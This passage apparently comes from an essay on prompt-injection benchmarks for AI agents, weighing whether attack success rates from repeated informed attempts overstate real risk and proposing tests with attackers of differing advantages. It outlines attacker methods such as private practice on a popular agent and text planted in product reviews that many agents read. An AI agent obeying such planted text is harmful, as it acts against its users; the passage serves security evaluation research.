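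Real attackers can also make up for some of what they don't know. They can install a popular agent and practice on it in private as many times as they like. Choi and colleagues note that this is one way to learn a product's data format. Attackers can also easily predict many user requests, such as a request to summarize the morning's email. An attacker who plants text in a product review that thousands of agents will read doesn't need repeated attempts against one person.

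The argument is therefore a convincing warning against treating an ASR from 200 informed attempts as the chance that the next malicious email will work. It is a much weaker reason to skip such tests, because one person may find a weakness after hundreds of attempts and then use it on everyone.

Benchmark designers could settle part of the dispute by running the same scenarios against attackers with different advantages. One attacker might know only which product the victim uses, another might also know the victim's request, and a third might see every response and have hundreds of attempts. Comparing their success rates would show how much each advantage helps. Researchers would need logs from companies that run agents to learn which attacker is closest to real ones, including records of how often the same sender tries again after a failure.
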